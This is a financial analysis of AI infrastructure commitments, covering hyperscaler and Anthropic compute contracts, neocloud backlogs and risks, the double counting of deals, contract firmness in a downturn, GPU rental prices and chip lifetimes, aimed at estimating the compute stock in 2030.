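The Microsoft and Oracle figures come from *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (中财网, August 2026). Sean's later total implies a combined figure of about $653 billion for the two companies, $64 billion more than the table shows. Earlier in 2026, Morgan Stanley counted only about $675 billion for all five companies.

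Lease totals look large because they add up many years of rent. Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years, so its $260 billion total is roughly $14 billion to $17 billion a year. The totals leave out variable charges such as electricity and maintenance, which 赵颖 puts at about 30% of Google's lease costs.

The companies may have secured a little over 40 GW of space, by a rough calculation that assumes the $1,304 billion pays for 15-year leases. Epoch AI estimates that everything except computing hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt, so a landlord who wanted a 12% return over 15 years would have to charge about $2 billion a year per gigawatt. The total would be about 35 GW with 20-year leases and just over 50 GW with 10-year leases. It would be lower if some of the money pays for equipment or power plants.

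Filling 40 GW would require about $1.2 trillion of computing hardware, which the leases generally do not cover. A company that takes over a building but delays installing the chips will owe rent without adding to the compute stock. Leases are therefore better evidence of how much compute these companies could install than of how much they will.

### What developers owe and what clouds expect to earn

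Many of AI developers' rental contracts are take-or-pay, which means the customer pays for an agreed amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. The seller includes the revenue it has yet to earn from these contracts in its reported backlog.

Anthropic's filings give the most detailed view of a developer's spending commitments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports minimum payments of $121 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, which Anthropic owes regardless of use, with some exceptions. Another $214 billion of the $895.4 billion total depends on conditions or comes with termination rights. Some suppliers, for example, still have to find financing, sites or permits. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed value.

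Anthropic is due to pay $70.7 billion for compute in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). At the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, its revenue over a year would be $68 billion, slightly less than those payments. It therefore needs its sales to keep growing, or investors to keep providing money. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time.

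Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company sizes its commitments so that it could pay for them even if growth were slow, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If its forecasts are sound, there is only about a 10% chance that sales will be too low to cover the contracts it has signed. But Anthropic's growth is very hard to forecast because it has recently been about twelvefold a year, and Amodei made the remark before the company signed many of its current contracts.

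OpenAI has no comparable filing. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years, and OpenAI had recently agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft. The ledger above omits OpenAI because these figures are a year old and the $1.4 trillion mixed signed contracts with looser agreements. Part of what OpenAI owes still appears in its suppliers' backlogs.

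Thoelcke puts CoreWeave's backlog at about $132.5 billion, which is nine years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If CoreWeave delivered the backlog over five years, the length of its typical contract, it would earn $26.5 billion a year and need roughly 1.8 times its current revenue-earning capacity. Oracle has a $664 billion backlog and expects at least $90 billion of revenue in its 2027 fiscal year. It also has to build or lease far more capacity to fulfill its contracts.

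Alphabet has a backlog of $568 billion, which it says comes mainly from Google Cloud. That includes $17 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, also reports that Alphabet has given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Alphabet would have to pay only if the companies responsible for the bills did not.

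AWS has said it is sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). This is useful evidence about demand for the next two years but weak evidence about 2030.

### How one deal appears in several totals

The purchase commitments, leases, Anthropic's contracts and the three backlogs add up to about $5.2 trillion, but this total counts many deals more than once. Gartner expects the world to spend about $6 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2027 to 2030, and because of the double counting, we can't conclude that companies have already contracted for most of it.

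Anthropic, for example, has promised to pay Google at least $121 billion. Google expects to receive that money, so Alphabet's backlog should include it too. Google has to install chips to provide the service. Suppose it spends half of the money on servers and orders them in advance. That order would appear in both Google's purchase commitments and its suppliers' backlogs. The suppliers then order wafers and memory, which might cost 40% of what Google pays for the servers.

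| Where the deal appears | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitments | $121 billion |
| Alphabet's backlog | $121 billion |
| Alphabet's purchase commitments | $61 billion (assumed) |
| Server and chip suppliers' backlogs | $61 billion (assumed) |
| Suppliers' orders for wafers and memory | $24 billion (assumed) |
| Sum of all five | $388 billion |

Google would buy only $61 billion of servers, less than a sixth of the sum. The overlap could be smaller than this if Google has not yet ordered all the servers, or if it serves Anthropic partly with servers it already has. The best way to estimate future additions to the compute stock is to count orders for hardware and leave out the rent that will pay for them.

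A deal can involve more companies. capefearadvisors describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, and information about the deal is spread across four other companies' filings. Adding Anthropic's rent, the debt and the guarantee would count the same chips three times.

Hyperscalers also rent from one another and from neoclouds, so their commitments overlap too. Part of Meta's $455 billion will pay for cloud services from other companies, which will have their own orders for the necessary chips. Nvidia had also promised to spend $27 billion on cloud services, according to 赵颖, so it was renting computing power from the kind of companies that buy its chips.

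Published totals can also be too low, because some real contracts are hard to find. CoreWeave announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but did not mention it in its filings with the US securities regulator, according to capefearadvisors. The totals also leave out everything Microsoft has ordered and the orders that Amazon can cancel.

### Commitments in years of spending

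The table divides each company's purchase commitments by the midpoint of its capital expenditure guidance for 2026, to give a sense of how large the commitments are.

| Company | Purchase commitments | Capital expenditure in 2026 | Years of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924 billion | $200 billion | 4.6 |
| Meta | $455 billion | $140 billion | 3.2 |
| Amazon, property and equipment only | $160 billion | $220 billion | 0.7 |
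| Microsoft | Not published | $170 billion | Unknown |

The ratios for Alphabet and Meta overstate future spending on chips and buildings, because their commitments include things that are not capital expenditure. Of the three companies, only Amazon reports property and equipment separately from other commitments, and they make up 63% of its combined total. If the same share applied to the others, Alphabet would have about 2.9 years of capital expenditure under contract and Meta about two, but nobody outside the companies knows the real shares. Counting maximum payments also raises Alphabet's figure, while excluding cancellable orders lowers Amazon's.

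In the third quarter, Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and network equipment and 35% on data centers. If it splits its future purchases the same way, 2.9 years of capital expenditure would include about $380 billion of servers and network equipment.

Measuring contracts in years of current spending also overstates how long they would last if spending rises. A contract that covers a full year at the 2026 rate would cover only about seven months if annual spending rose by 70%.

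### When the money is due

The companies give different amounts of detail about timing. Amazon publishes a figure for each year, while Alphabet gives a figure only for the next 12 months and a general indication for the period after that.

| | Due by the end of 2027 | Due by the end of 2028 | Due by the end of 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, purchases | $213 billion by September 2027 | Not given | Not given; most supply payments by 2031 | $924 billion |
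| Meta, contracts | $167 billion | Not given | Not given | $455 billion |
| Amazon, property and equipment | $78 billion | $103 billion | $157 billion | $160 billion |
| Anthropic, all commitments | $71 billion by September 2027 | Not given | $452 billion | $901 billion |

Amazon's payments due under firm orders fall from $64 billion in 2027, equal to 29% of its 2026 capital expenditure, to $25 billion in 2028. They stay at about that level through 2029 and are $29 billion in 2030. Amazon will almost certainly spend far more than $25 billion in 2028, but most of those purchases are not yet binding.

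Half of Anthropic's commitments fall after 2030. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, it is due to pay $381 billion, or about $117 billion a year. That is nearly three times its annualized spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

### How much of 2030 is covered

Estimating the 2030 total requires assumptions about when payments fall due. Alphabet has $711 billion due after September 2027. If it pays 85% of that in equal amounts through the end of 2031, it will pay about $142 billion a year. Meta has $287 billion due after 2027, or $57 billion a year if it pays evenly over five years. If 63% of both companies' payments go to property and equipment, as at Amazon, that comes to about $125 billion a year. Amazon's contracts add $29 billion in 2030, for a total of roughly $150 billion.

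The same method gives about $275 billion for 2027 and $150 billion for 2028. The next table compares these amounts with the three companies' combined capital expenditure in three scenarios. Starting from $560 billion in 2026, their spending stays flat, grows 17% a year as Gartner expects for the world, or grows 57% a year as the 2.2x compute trend requires.

| Year | Contracted purchases | Share if spending stays flat | Share if it grows 17% a year | Share if it grows 57% a year |
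|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $275 billion | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| 2028 | $150 billion | 27% | 20% | 11% |
| 2030 | $150 billion | 27% | 14% | 4% |

Additions rise and fall with chip spending, so these percentages also roughly estimate the share of each year's additions under contract. They apply only to Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, which account for a little over half of the nearly $1 trillion that Gartner expects the world to spend in 2026. If nobody else had signed contracts for 2030, worldwide coverage that year would be 15% with flat spending, 8% on Gartner's path and 2.5% on the trend. If everyone else had signed as much relative to their spending, the table's percentages would apply worldwide.

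On Gartner's path, existing contracts cover 8% to 14% of 2030 additions. The share could be lower, because payments will more likely shrink toward 2031 than stay level, and Alphabet may never owe its maximum amounts. It could be higher if chips make up more of the commitments than they do in Amazon's split. Energy contracts tend to last longest, so hardware may account for more than 63% of the payments due by 2030.

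Contracts signed from now on matter more than any of these adjustments. Meta alone added $390 billion to the total in six months. If companies kept signing at that rate, they could have most of 2030's compute under contract by the end of 2028. The September figures predate the worst of the autumn's share price falls, so any slowdown in signing since then would not appear in them.

Rental contracts guarantee fewer new chips in 2030 than their size suggests. If a developer agrees to pay the same rent every year from 2028 to 2030, the cloud company can install the chips in 2028 and collect the rent for three years without buying any more. The contract helps pay for the 2030 stock, but it requires no new chips in 2030 unless the promised capacity grows or old chips need replacing.

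Anthropic's contracts come to an average of $117 billion a year, which would rent between 10 and 11 GW at about $11 billion per gigawatt per year. That price includes a little for electricity and assumes that a cloud company recovers the cost of its hardware over five years and its buildings over 15, with a 12% return on both. The capacity rented would be about a third of the 30 GW that Europe 2031 estimates the world had at the start of 2026, but less than 4% of the 300 GW that the AI Futures Project forecasts for 2030.

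## How firm those contracts would be in a downturn

A signed contract for future compute leads to running chips only if four things are true:

1. The contract obliges the buyer to pay and gives it no easy way out.
2. The buyer has the money when payments fall due.
3. The seller can finance, build and power the capacity on time.
4. Neither side would rather change the deal.

These conditions mostly hold in a boom, when customers are short of chips and lenders lend readily. In a downturn they could fail together. If investors stop funding an AI developer, banks may also refuse to lend to the neocloud that is building for it. The neocloud would then deliver late, which may give the developer a right to end the contract. The survival of contracts during a boom is therefore weak evidence that similar contracts would survive a slump.

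### What the contracts require

Take-or-pay contracts accounted for more than 98% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Customers had paid 15% to 25% of the total price in advance. The contracts require "payment regardless of the level of utilization", according to *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, a collection of extracts from the company's disclosures.

This protects CoreWeave if a customer has no use for the chips, but not if CoreWeave fails to supply them. Most of its contracts promise a certain level of service, and it owes credits or refunds if it falls short. It has already had to give credits to a customer whose project did not get enough power. It warns that customers could also terminate their contracts, in which case it might have to return prepayments and would lose the remaining rent. CoreWeave (2026) also counts future revenue in its backlog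 on the assumption that it will meet its delivery and availability requirements.

Nscale's contract with Anthropic has a clearer exit. According to Li Jia's *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, a Chinese report on Nscale's share prospectus, the $44.6 billion deal can end if Nscale misses certain milestones or fails to meet strict standards for continuous supply. Such a clause is worth much more to the customer in a slump. If Nscale were late and market rents had fallen 30% since signing, Anthropic could leave, rent the same capacity elsewhere and save about $13 billion over the life of the contract. If rents had risen instead, it would probably accept the delay.

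Prepayments discourage customers from abandoning a contract they have no right to end. A 20% advance on a five-year contract equals a year's rent, and the seller can also claim damages. But CoreWeave uses up the advance as it provides the service, so the protection shrinks over time.

CoreWeave puts chips and customer contracts into separate subsidiaries, which borrow against them. The subsidiaries use the rent from customers to pay running costs and lenders first, and CoreWeave receives only what remains. CoreWeave also guarantees the loans unconditionally, which makes them safer for lenders. But if a large customer stopped paying, CoreWeave would have to cover the debt with money it could otherwise spend on new chips, which could make future construction less certain.

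Chip suppliers provide some guarantees too. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes a $6.3 billion agreement that requires Nvidia, until April 2032, to pay for capacity CoreWeave can't sell to others. This amount is only about 5% of CoreWeave's backlog. Nvidia also supports roughly $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations.

A customer that broke its rental contract would reduce additions to the compute stock most if the seller had not yet bought the chips. CoreWeave says it generally orders only the components it needs for its customers' contracts, and it has no long-term agreements that guarantee supply. If a customer left early enough, CoreWeave might never order the chips.

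### Whether the buyers could pay

A few customers account for most of the neoclouds' business. The Nscale and Nebius figures below come from Li Jia, and the SB Energy figure comes from Parekh.

| Seller | Measure | Largest customers |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $5.1 billion of revenue in 2025 | Microsoft, 67% |
| Nscale | $103 billion of contracts | Microsoft and Anthropic, 85% |
| SB Energy | $430 billion of contracted future revenue | Mostly OpenAI |
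| Nebius | Annual revenue | Microsoft and Meta, about half |

Concentration matters less when the customer is Microsoft or Meta, which could pay the rent from their other businesses. Alpha Spread, an investment research site, reports that CoreWeave told investors in November 2025 that no single customer made up more than 35% of its backlog, down from 85% at the start of the year. Customers with investment-grade credit ratings made up more than 60%. If the mix hasn't changed, weaker or unrated customers could owe as much as $53 billion of the current backlog. CoreWeave has no insurance against customers who don't pay.

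OpenAI is the largest risk of this kind. If "mostly" means at least half, it has promised SB Energy $215 billion or more. It also agreed in 2025 to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft and up to about $22.4 billion from CoreWeave. These commitments total roughly $487 billion or more, almost ten times OpenAI's annualized revenue. The $130 billion reportedly on its balance sheet would cover little more than a quarter of that. The total excludes Oracle, which has $18 billion of debt tied to a single project for OpenAI in New Mexico. The payments are spread over many years, and some deals may overlap or include conditions, but OpenAI can't pay for them all without much higher revenue or more money from investors.

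According to its filings, Anthropic is due to pay an average of $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, while its revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. About 24% of its commitments depend on conditions or come with termination rights. If Anthropic could get out of all of those, and they made up the same share of each year's payments, it would still owe about $89 billion a year. Anthropic would need 31% more revenue to cover that amount, or 72% more to cover the full $117 billion, before it paid any staff. The company grew 47% in one quarter, so it could easily reach those levels if it kept growing at that pace. If growth stopped at the 2026 level, its revenue would not cover even the reduced payments.

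A developer's default would not directly cancel a hyperscaler's chip orders. If Anthropic stopped paying Google, Google would still owe its suppliers, and it has other income to pay them with. The earlier estimate that contracts cover 8% to 14% of 2030 additions is based on purchases by Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, so it already excludes the weakest buyers. A default would mainly give those companies less reason to sign new contracts.

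### Whether the sellers could build

Nscale is an example of how far a seller's contracts can exceed its capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, puts its customer contracts at $103.4 billion. According to Li Jia, only $2.6 billion of that was active at the end of August, and the company's revenue was $141 million in the first half of the year. Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, reports that the company has $5.5 billion of debt and told investors, "We will require additional capital to fund our business".

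The Anthropic project alone would need far more money than Nscale has raised. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* describes a six-year contract for about 460 megawatts in West Virginia. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $20 billion to build. Nscale hoped to raise up to $3 billion in a public share offering, and in November it still had no binding financing offer for the project. Nscale needs a loan to meet the contract's milestones, but lenders know that Anthropic can leave if Nscale misses them.

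CoreWeave has a much longer record of delivering, but it also depends on new financing. At the end of 2025 it was running about 850 megawatts of the 3.1 gigawatts it had under contract with power and data center providers. It paid lenders $4.4 billion that year, more than the $3.1 billion its operations brought in. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports that CoreWeave plans $37 billion to $39 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 and expects about $13 billion of revenue.

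CoreWeave has ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*), but it may still be able to borrow against its chips and customer contracts. In March 2026 it arranged an $8.5 billion loan on that basis at about 5.9%, while its first such loan, in 2023, had an effective rate of 15%. Lenders had evidently come to trust good contracts. But the 2026 loan predates the autumn credit squeeze, so it doesn't show whether lenders would offer similar terms on the same contracts now.

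Dina reports that Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030. This could make some contracts firmer, because a hyperscaler that bought a struggling neocloud could finance the unfinished sites from its own cash. However, it might also drop the sites it didn't want.

### How deals have changed so far

A planned project can fall through in three ways: cancellation, deferral or transfer. Only a cancellation permanently removes compute from the planned stock, because nobody builds the capacity. In a deferral, the same customer gets the capacity later, and in a transfer, another customer takes it over.

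| Project | What happened | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, November 2025 | A builder was late and the customer accepted new dates | Deferral |
| Nscale in Norway, April 2026 | OpenAI left and Microsoft took its place | Transfer |
| Nscale in West Virginia, summer 2026 | Microsoft left and Anthropic signed | Transfer of at least part |
| Google in Finland, October 2026 | Work stopped after local opposition | Deferral or cancellation |
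| Nscale in Loughton, England, October 2026 | Microsoft left a site that lacks power | Deferral or cancellation |

In the CoreWeave case, Fortune (2025) reported that the customer agreed to later delivery and a later end date, so the contract kept its full value. CoreWeave cut its planned 2025 capital expenditure from at least $20 billion to no more than $14 billion, but the midpoint of its revenue forecast fell only 3%. Alpha Spread says most of the delayed spending moved to the first quarter of 2026.

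A delay like that has little effect on a forecast for 2030, and it could even raise the stock slightly. If the price-performance of chips improves 1.4x a year, money spent in 2029 rather than 2027 buys almost twice as much compute. A delay from 2029 to 2031 would lower the 2030 stock, because the chips would arrive too late to count.

The West Virginia site's expected customer changed before anyone had a binding contract. Nscale (2026) announced in March that Microsoft had signed a letter of intent, usually a non-binding statement of plans, for up to 1.35 gigawatts. TechFeed, a Japanese technology website, summarizes reports that Microsoft withdrew in the summer after reviewing its data centers, and that Google also turned down the capacity. Anthropic signed its contract on August 26.

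Nscale still got a good price. Anthropic's contract comes to about $16 billion per gigawatt per year, well above the $11 billion estimated earlier as enough to recover the cost with a 12% return. The transfer saved at least part of the planned compute, but Anthropic took only about a third of what Microsoft had considered, and it is a riskier customer because it depends far more than Microsoft does on continued growth.

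In Norway, a stronger company also replaced a weaker one. Li Jia writes that OpenAI left joint projects with Nscale in Norway and the UK in April. Microsoft took over in Norway, and Google planned to do so in the UK. Kommersant's *The Telegraph* (2026), a Russian summary of the British newspaper's reporting, says that Nscale's main Norwegian site is six months behind schedule, a delay that a new tenant does not shorten.

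Microsoft pulled out of Loughton for a different reason, slow access to power, according to Patrizio's *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (2026). It confirmed its departure in October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Kommersant reports that the site may not get electricity until the 2030s, although Nscale is looking for other sources. If the site has no power by 2030, it will add nothing to the stock by then, whoever rents it. Microsoft can still install chips elsewhere, so losing the site may not reduce the world's total compute.

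This makes counts of abandoned projects hard to interpret. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) describes a huge number of projects falling through. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter of 2026. Four quarters at that rate would total about $256 billion, or 4% of the $6 trillion that Gartner expects companies to spend from 2027 to 2030. Some developers will build elsewhere, which would reduce the loss, but suitable sites are getting scarcer. Parekh reports that more than 1,000 US communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026, and that utility regulators were refusing grid connections to projects that didn't bring their own power.

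In most of the five deals in the table, a site was late or a customer changed its plans while other companies were still looking for capacity. No customer stopped paying for working chips. OpenAI's departures would have been much more damaging if Microsoft and Google had been cutting back at the same time.

### Why sellers might accept lower prices

In 2026, sellers had little reason to renegotiate. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog* reports that CoreWeave raised prices by 25% in July, so if a customer left, CoreWeave could probably charge the next one more. In a slump, market prices for compute could fall below the contract price, and a struggling customer might ask to pay less or spread its payments over more years.

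A seller could refuse to lower the price and sue, but it may do better by agreeing. A customer that goes bankrupt might pay only a fraction of what it owes, and the seller would then have to find a new tenant at the lower market price. If a contract charges $11 billion a year, the market price has fallen to $7 billion, and the customer really can't pay the full amount, both sides gain by settling on $8 billion.

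How far the price can fall depends on how much the seller has already built. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier rent estimate, with electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour, and excludes the costs of staff and repairs.

| What the seller has already paid for | Lowest yearly rent per gigawatt that makes it worth continuing | Reduction from $11 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Building and chips | $0.6 billion | 94% |
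| Building only | $8.9 billion | 19% |
| Nothing | $11 billion | None |

Once the chips are installed, the owner has already spent the money on them, and switching them off saves only the electricity and some upkeep. The owner would therefore rent them out at almost any price rather than leave them idle. Broken contracts would do little to reduce the compute already running, even if they hurt the seller's profits.

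The owner of an empty building must still decide whether to buy chips. If rents fell by more than about a fifth, the purchase would no longer earn a 12% return. But chips would probably become cheaper in a slump too. If hardware cost a fifth less, the owner could still earn 12% with rents 34% below their original level. An owner who paid the original price for hardware, and was willing to recover only that cost with no return, could accept rents about 40% lower.

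Sellers with long building leases, such as CoreWeave, have a further reason to fill the space, since a tenant who covers even part of the sellers' own rent reduces their losses. Debt could prevent such a deal, since a neocloud that accepts a low rent may be unable to repay its loans. But a lender that took over the site would face the same choice and would usually recover more by cutting the rent than by leaving the site idle.

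## What happens to chips and data centers already built

Dina (2026) reports in *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk* that AI assets worth more than $4 trillion could face write-downs through 2032 if spending stays on its current path. Financial losses don't by themselves take chips out of service, because an owner will keep a written-down chip running as long as rent exceeds the cost of power, cooling, space and upkeep. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko says investors lost heavily in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, but revenue covered the new lines' running expenses, so hardly any went unused.

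### When an owner would switch off an H100

Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If cooling and other overheads add a quarter, each chip needs 1.6 kilowatts. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what industrial customers pay in the United States, the electricity costs 14 cents an hour. Repairs, staff and insurance might add another 10 cents, a guess that is probably high. The owner would therefore switch the chip off only if its rent fell below about 24 cents an hour.

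Actual rents are far higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed neocloud deals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices. The table uses the lower figure.

| Situation | Switch-off rent per hour | Fall from $2.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at 7 cents, as in the earlier rent estimate | $0.21 | 92% |
| Electricity at 9 cents | $0.24 | 91% |
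| Electricity at 20 cents | $0.42 | 85% |
| 9 cents, customers rent the chip half the time | $0.48 | 82% |
| 9 cents, owner can also stop paying for the space | $0.53 | 81% |

Rent for data center space affects the decision to turn chips off only if the chips' owner could then stop paying it. At the $2 billion a year per gigawatt estimated earlier, rent comes to about 29 cents an hour for each H100. But a neocloud with a 15-year lease owes that rent whether its chips are on or off, so it would keep them running as long as each earned at least 24 cents an hour.

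Owners would shut down older chips first. An A100 does a little under a third of the work of an H100 but costs about 19 cents an hour to run on the same assumptions. If customers pay only for the work done, A100s stop covering their running costs when H100 rents fall to about 60 cents an hour. The effect on the stock would be small, since chips sold in 2022 and 2023 make up about 3% of it. A new B300, by contrast, costs perhaps 30 cents an hour to run and rents for more than $10.

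Some owners already accept rents close to their running costs. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists an H100 for 16 cents an hour, an A100 for 13 cents and a V100, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, for 5 cents. These are the cheapest listings, not typical prices, and some listings are for spot capacity, which the owner can usually take back at short notice. The prices suggest that owners would rather rent out a spare chip for a few cents an hour than leave it idle.

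### Rents turned down in November 2026

Rents for AI chips rose for most of 2026 and then fell in November. The Chinese report *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives prices from Ornn, which compiles an index of completed deals.

| Chip | Rent per hour, late November | Fall from autumn peak |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | $10.87 | 24% |
| B200 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| H200 | $6.53 | 16% |

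The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it is odd that its rental price here is more than twice the $2.74 that EconoTimes gives for the H100. The two indexes probably cover different customers and contracts. If H100s rent for closer to the H200 price, their owners have even less reason to switch them off.

SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly drop on record for most contract lengths, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SemiAnalysis blames new supply rather than weak demand. For most of 2026, buyers had locked up almost all new chips in five-year contracts, and hardly anyone traded contracts of under three years. Three sources of short-term capacity then appeared:

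- An Nvidia program with smaller cloud companies is bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
- SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short contracts.
- New US export rules left about 300 megawatts, previously rented to foreign customers, in need of new tenants.

Together they amount to nearly 4 gigawatts, more than a tenth of the 30 gigawatts that Europe 2031 estimates the world had at the start of the year. SemiAnalysis also found that more deals were made at the lower prices. Weak demand would normally reduce the number of deals, so the increase supports SemiAnalysis's explanation.

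The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, however, describes a "sudden overhang of supply". SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from at least $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, about what its largest customers pay. Small customers had been paying extra because chips were scarce, and most of that premium has gone. Musk says rents are falling mainly for clusters of under 5,000 chips. As a seller, he has an interest in saying so, but SpaceX was also looking to rent GB300 chips immediately, which a company with a general surplus would not need to do.

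Contract prices suggest that sellers had long expected rents to fall. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter, compares yearly revenue per megawatt:

| Length of contract | Yearly revenue per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | About $40 million |
| Three years | More than $20 million |
| Five years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

A seller that could earn $40 million in the first year on short contracts would accept about $14 million a year for five years only if it expected rents to fall by roughly 55% a year. The 55% is an upper estimate, because sellers give a discount for certainty and some of the five-year deals predate the latest rise in rents.

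### Installed, powered, rented and useful

An installed chip may have no power, a powered chip may have no customer, and a rented chip may do nothing useful. A slump would affect the numbers of installed, powered, rented and usefully employed chips differently. Weak demand first reduces the number of chips that customers rent, while the installed stock, which forecasters try to estimate, keeps growing as chips already on order arrive.

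There is some evidence for each step, but it comes from different sources. Epoch AI's figures imply that 60% to 80% of the chips delivered by the end of 2025 were running. Oracle said that customers were using 97.9% of its AI chips. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, kept 27,756 V100 chips more than 80% busy for five and a half years. If these shares applied everywhere, 47 to 63 of every 100 delivered chips would be doing work at any moment. But typical use at AI companies could be much lower, because a commercial service has to keep chips free for busy hours, while Oak Ridge runs scientific calculations for researchers who wait in a queue.

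A busy chip can produce little of value. Take-or-pay contracts make this harder to see, because customers who must pay for a chip whether or not they use it may run work on it that they would never have paid for separately. In a slump, rented capacity could therefore stay high for years after useful work had declined.

Some chips sit in storage because they lack power, and a slump might reduce their number. The roughly $5 billion of racks that Amazon expected to receive early would lose value in storage. If new chips improve 1.4x a year, a rack stored for six months does about 15% less work per dollar than one bought six months later. If companies ordered fewer chips while builders finished the sites under way, stored racks would get power sooner and a larger share of delivered chips would be in operation.

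### How long chips last

The public argument about chip lifetimes is mostly about accounting. In an example from *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026), a company that buys a $40,000 chip and expects to use it for four years records an expense of $10,000 a year, called depreciation. If it assumes eight years instead, the annual expense halves and reported profit rises, although the company has received no extra cash. Large cloud companies generally assume about six years, while critics argue for two to four.

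The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. He is more concerned that American accounting rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, and that when a company changes its estimate, it adjusts depreciation only for future years.

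The physical evidence suggests that AI chips can last a long time. Google shut down its last P100s nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 eight years after its launch. Zeoli says that none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working. These figures count from launch, however, so a chip that Google bought two years after launch would have served only seven years.

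Zeoli found that Delta, an American academic cluster, had to replace 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. The H100 figure is based on only two replacements, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Even at 3%, about five in six chips would survive six years. Critics often cite a 9% yearly failure rate for the H100, which comes from a Meta training run where 16,384 chips had 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days. That rate counts all of these interruptions, but most memory errors need only a restart.

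Rajgopal points out that a chip's still working doesn't show that the accounting is right or that the investment pays. A chip can run for nine years and earn most of its money in the first three. If new chips offered 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, competition would lower rents by 29% a year. A chip would then earn 73% of its six-year rent in the first three years, but spreading its cost evenly over six years would charge only half of that cost to those years. Reported profits would be too high early on and too low later, even if six years were the correct useful life. Zeoli reaches a similar conclusion about hyperscalers' current profits.

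*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that CoreWeave's lenders also agreed to value its chips on a six-year schedule, in equal steps down to zero. This is weaker support for the six-year figure than it seems. A typical customer contract repays CoreWeave's hardware debt within five years, so the lenders may never depend on the chips' value in the sixth year.

The compute stock depends on when a chip's rent drops below its running cost. The table shows how many years an H100 that now rents for $2.74 an hour would take to reach that point.

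| Path of rents | Owner must pay for the space anyway | Owner can stop paying for the space |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 29% a year | 7.2 years | 4.9 years |
| Halve at once, then fall 29% a year | 5.2 years | 2.8 years |
| Fall 55% a year | 3.0 years | 2.1 years |

If rents fell 29% a year, H100s bought in 2023 would still be running at the end of 2030. If rents halved before continuing that decline, owners who could give up the space housing those chips would shut them down in 2029. The critics' lifetimes would be realistic only if rents collapsed, and even then newer chips would run longer. A B300 that rents for $10.87 today would cover its running costs for about four and a half years if rents fell 55% a year. Most chips from the boom's largest years would therefore still be running in 2030, so the four-year life used in the earlier stock calculation looks too short.

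### When scarce power shortens a chip's life

An owner with no spare electricity might replace an H100 long before its rent fell to 24 cents, because a new chip could do more work with the same power. Dean's forecast implies that a chip from 2027 does about 2.4 times as much work per watt as one from 2023.

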